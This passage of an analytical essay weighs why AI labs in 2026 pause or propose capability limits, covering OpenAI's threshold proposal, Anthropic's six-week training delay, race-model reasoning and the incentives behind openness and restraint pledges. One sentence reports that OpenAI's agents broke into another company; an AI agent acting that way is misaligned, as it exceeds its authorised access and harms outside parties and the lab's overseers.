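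Within hours of Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and Brockman suggested shared limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Labs could raise the limits as safety techniques improved, but a lab would have to prove that its safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold. Altman and Brockman called the September pause costly and wanted common standards so that careful labs wouldn't lose out, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. OpenAI left open who would enforce the limits. It proposed to base them partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. However, InfoCom reports that OpenAI's chief scientist conceded that perplexity figures are hard to compare between labs, and outsiders can't verify the ones OpenAI has published.

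### Can leaders afford to hold back?

One reading of these events is that only a lab in the lead can hold back. In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, a leader that knows how far ahead it is takes precautions in proportion to its lead, and Anthropic has now written something similar into its policy. The delay of Mythos fits this reading best. By Amodei's account, Anthropic was months ahead and used part of that lead to be cautious.

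Anthropic's six-week delay in November is a harder case. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier labs are "rarely more than a few months apart". At the recent pace of Epoch's index, six weeks is worth a little under 2 points. OpenAI's and Anthropic's public models were level on that index in late November, so Anthropic was risking first place. It was also giving up part of its lead over Chinese labs. Amodei put the American lead at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, and six weeks is more than a tenth of even the longer figure. The lead over China may matter most to Anthropic, because Amodei's main objection to stopping altogether is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

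OpenAI's August pause goes against this reading, since Anthropic was ahead at the time. But OpenAI had just learned that its agents had broken into another company, and a lab in that situation faces lawsuits, regulators and frightened customers whatever its rank. Safety concerns alone could also explain the pause. The incidents of 2026 happened at labs in different positions, including Meta and Google, so they are weak evidence on whether being ahead makes a lab more careful.

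It is also hard to know how much anyone gave up. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see when training begins. The company kept selling new models throughout the autumn, including Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. In its October stock market filing, it had already listed a delay of more than a month, apparently the same one, among the risks to investors. After the listing, it presented the delay as an example to the industry. The earlier disclosure does make it more believable that Anthropic moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal trouble.

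Despite the delay, the shares rose about 7% when the market opened (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed almost 16% higher. An index provider was adding the stock that day, which obliged some funds to buy it, so the rise doesn't show what investors thought of the delay. Pressure against pausing may come later. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) argued that investors should ask whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target.

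### Or do they want to keep their rank?

The less flattering reading is that leaders ask for a slowdown because it would preserve their lead. Critics of the September essay said that tighter rules could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over standards. The Chinese outlet TMTPost noted in June, in *Anthropic"狼来了*, that within ten days Anthropic had filed for its stock market listing, called for a halt and launched a new model. Anthropic offered at that time to slow down only if every rival did the same, a pledge that Tech Trenches said "never has to be kept".

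A slowdown protects the leader's position if all labs pause for the same length of time, but a cap on capability lets followers catch up. Suppose the leader scores 174 on Epoch's index, a follower scores 168, and both gain 15 points a year. If both must stop for six weeks, the leader is still 6 points ahead afterwards. If a law instead forbids anyone to go above 176 until safeguards improve, the leader reaches the limit in less than two months and the follower reaches it after about six months.

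The proposals of November 2026 mix these forms. Amodei wants to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, and OpenAI wants limits relative to human ability. Both would bind the most capable lab first, although a lab with a large safety team might get permission to continue sooner. Amodei also wants a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before anyone may use a significantly more capable model to build the next one. The more a lab's own models speed up its research, the more this would slow it down, and METR's findings suggest that the effect on Anthropic would be large. Compulsory testing and resident evaluators would instead burden small companies more, since large ones can pay for them more easily.

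The reactions of trailing labs don't settle the matter either. If a slowdown helped only the leaders, the trailing labs should have objected. Zuckerberg objected, but Musk and Hassabis supported the call even though they were also behind on most measures. Their support committed them to very little. On 29 November, a day before Amodei's second essay, Google DeepMind credited the latest leap in its Gemini models to AI that improves AI, according to Constantin.

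Anthropic reports that it slowed down alone, though only by six weeks. This counts against the cynical reading that it wants only to hold its rank, since a lab with only that aim would have no reason to do this. It doesn't refute that reading, because a short pause can also help a lab argue for rules that apply to everyone while giving up little.

### Why a lead affects the two kinds of promise differently

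A lab that keeps an openness pledge gives away what makes it the leader, so it has more to lose by keeping the pledge as its lead grows. A lab that keeps a restraint pledge gives up time. A lab with a large lead can spare some, but a close second risks falling too far behind to catch up, and a lab whose lead has shrunk to a few weeks faces much the same choice. The race game played for £2 provided only weak evidence that people who fall behind take more risks, but the labs have written the same logic into their policies.

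Pledges to publish and pledges to pause fail at different moments. OpenAI stopped publishing the design of its flagship model with GPT-4, when it was clearly ahead. Anthropic replaced its written commitment to pause with an argument about what would happen if it fell behind, though it was ahead at the time. The two pledges would also conflict in a lab that made both, because publishing its models shrinks the lead that would let it pause.

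A restraint pledge can also require little sacrifice from a lab that is behind, but only if the lab is so far behind that it has nothing dangerous to withhold, as OpenAI was when it offered to stand aside. Pledges require more sacrifice when labs are close, as the leading labs have been for most of 2026. Amodei has said that Anthropic will extend its delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. If a rival has released a clearly better model by then, Anthropic will have to decide whether to keep waiting while behind, which its current policy doesn't require.
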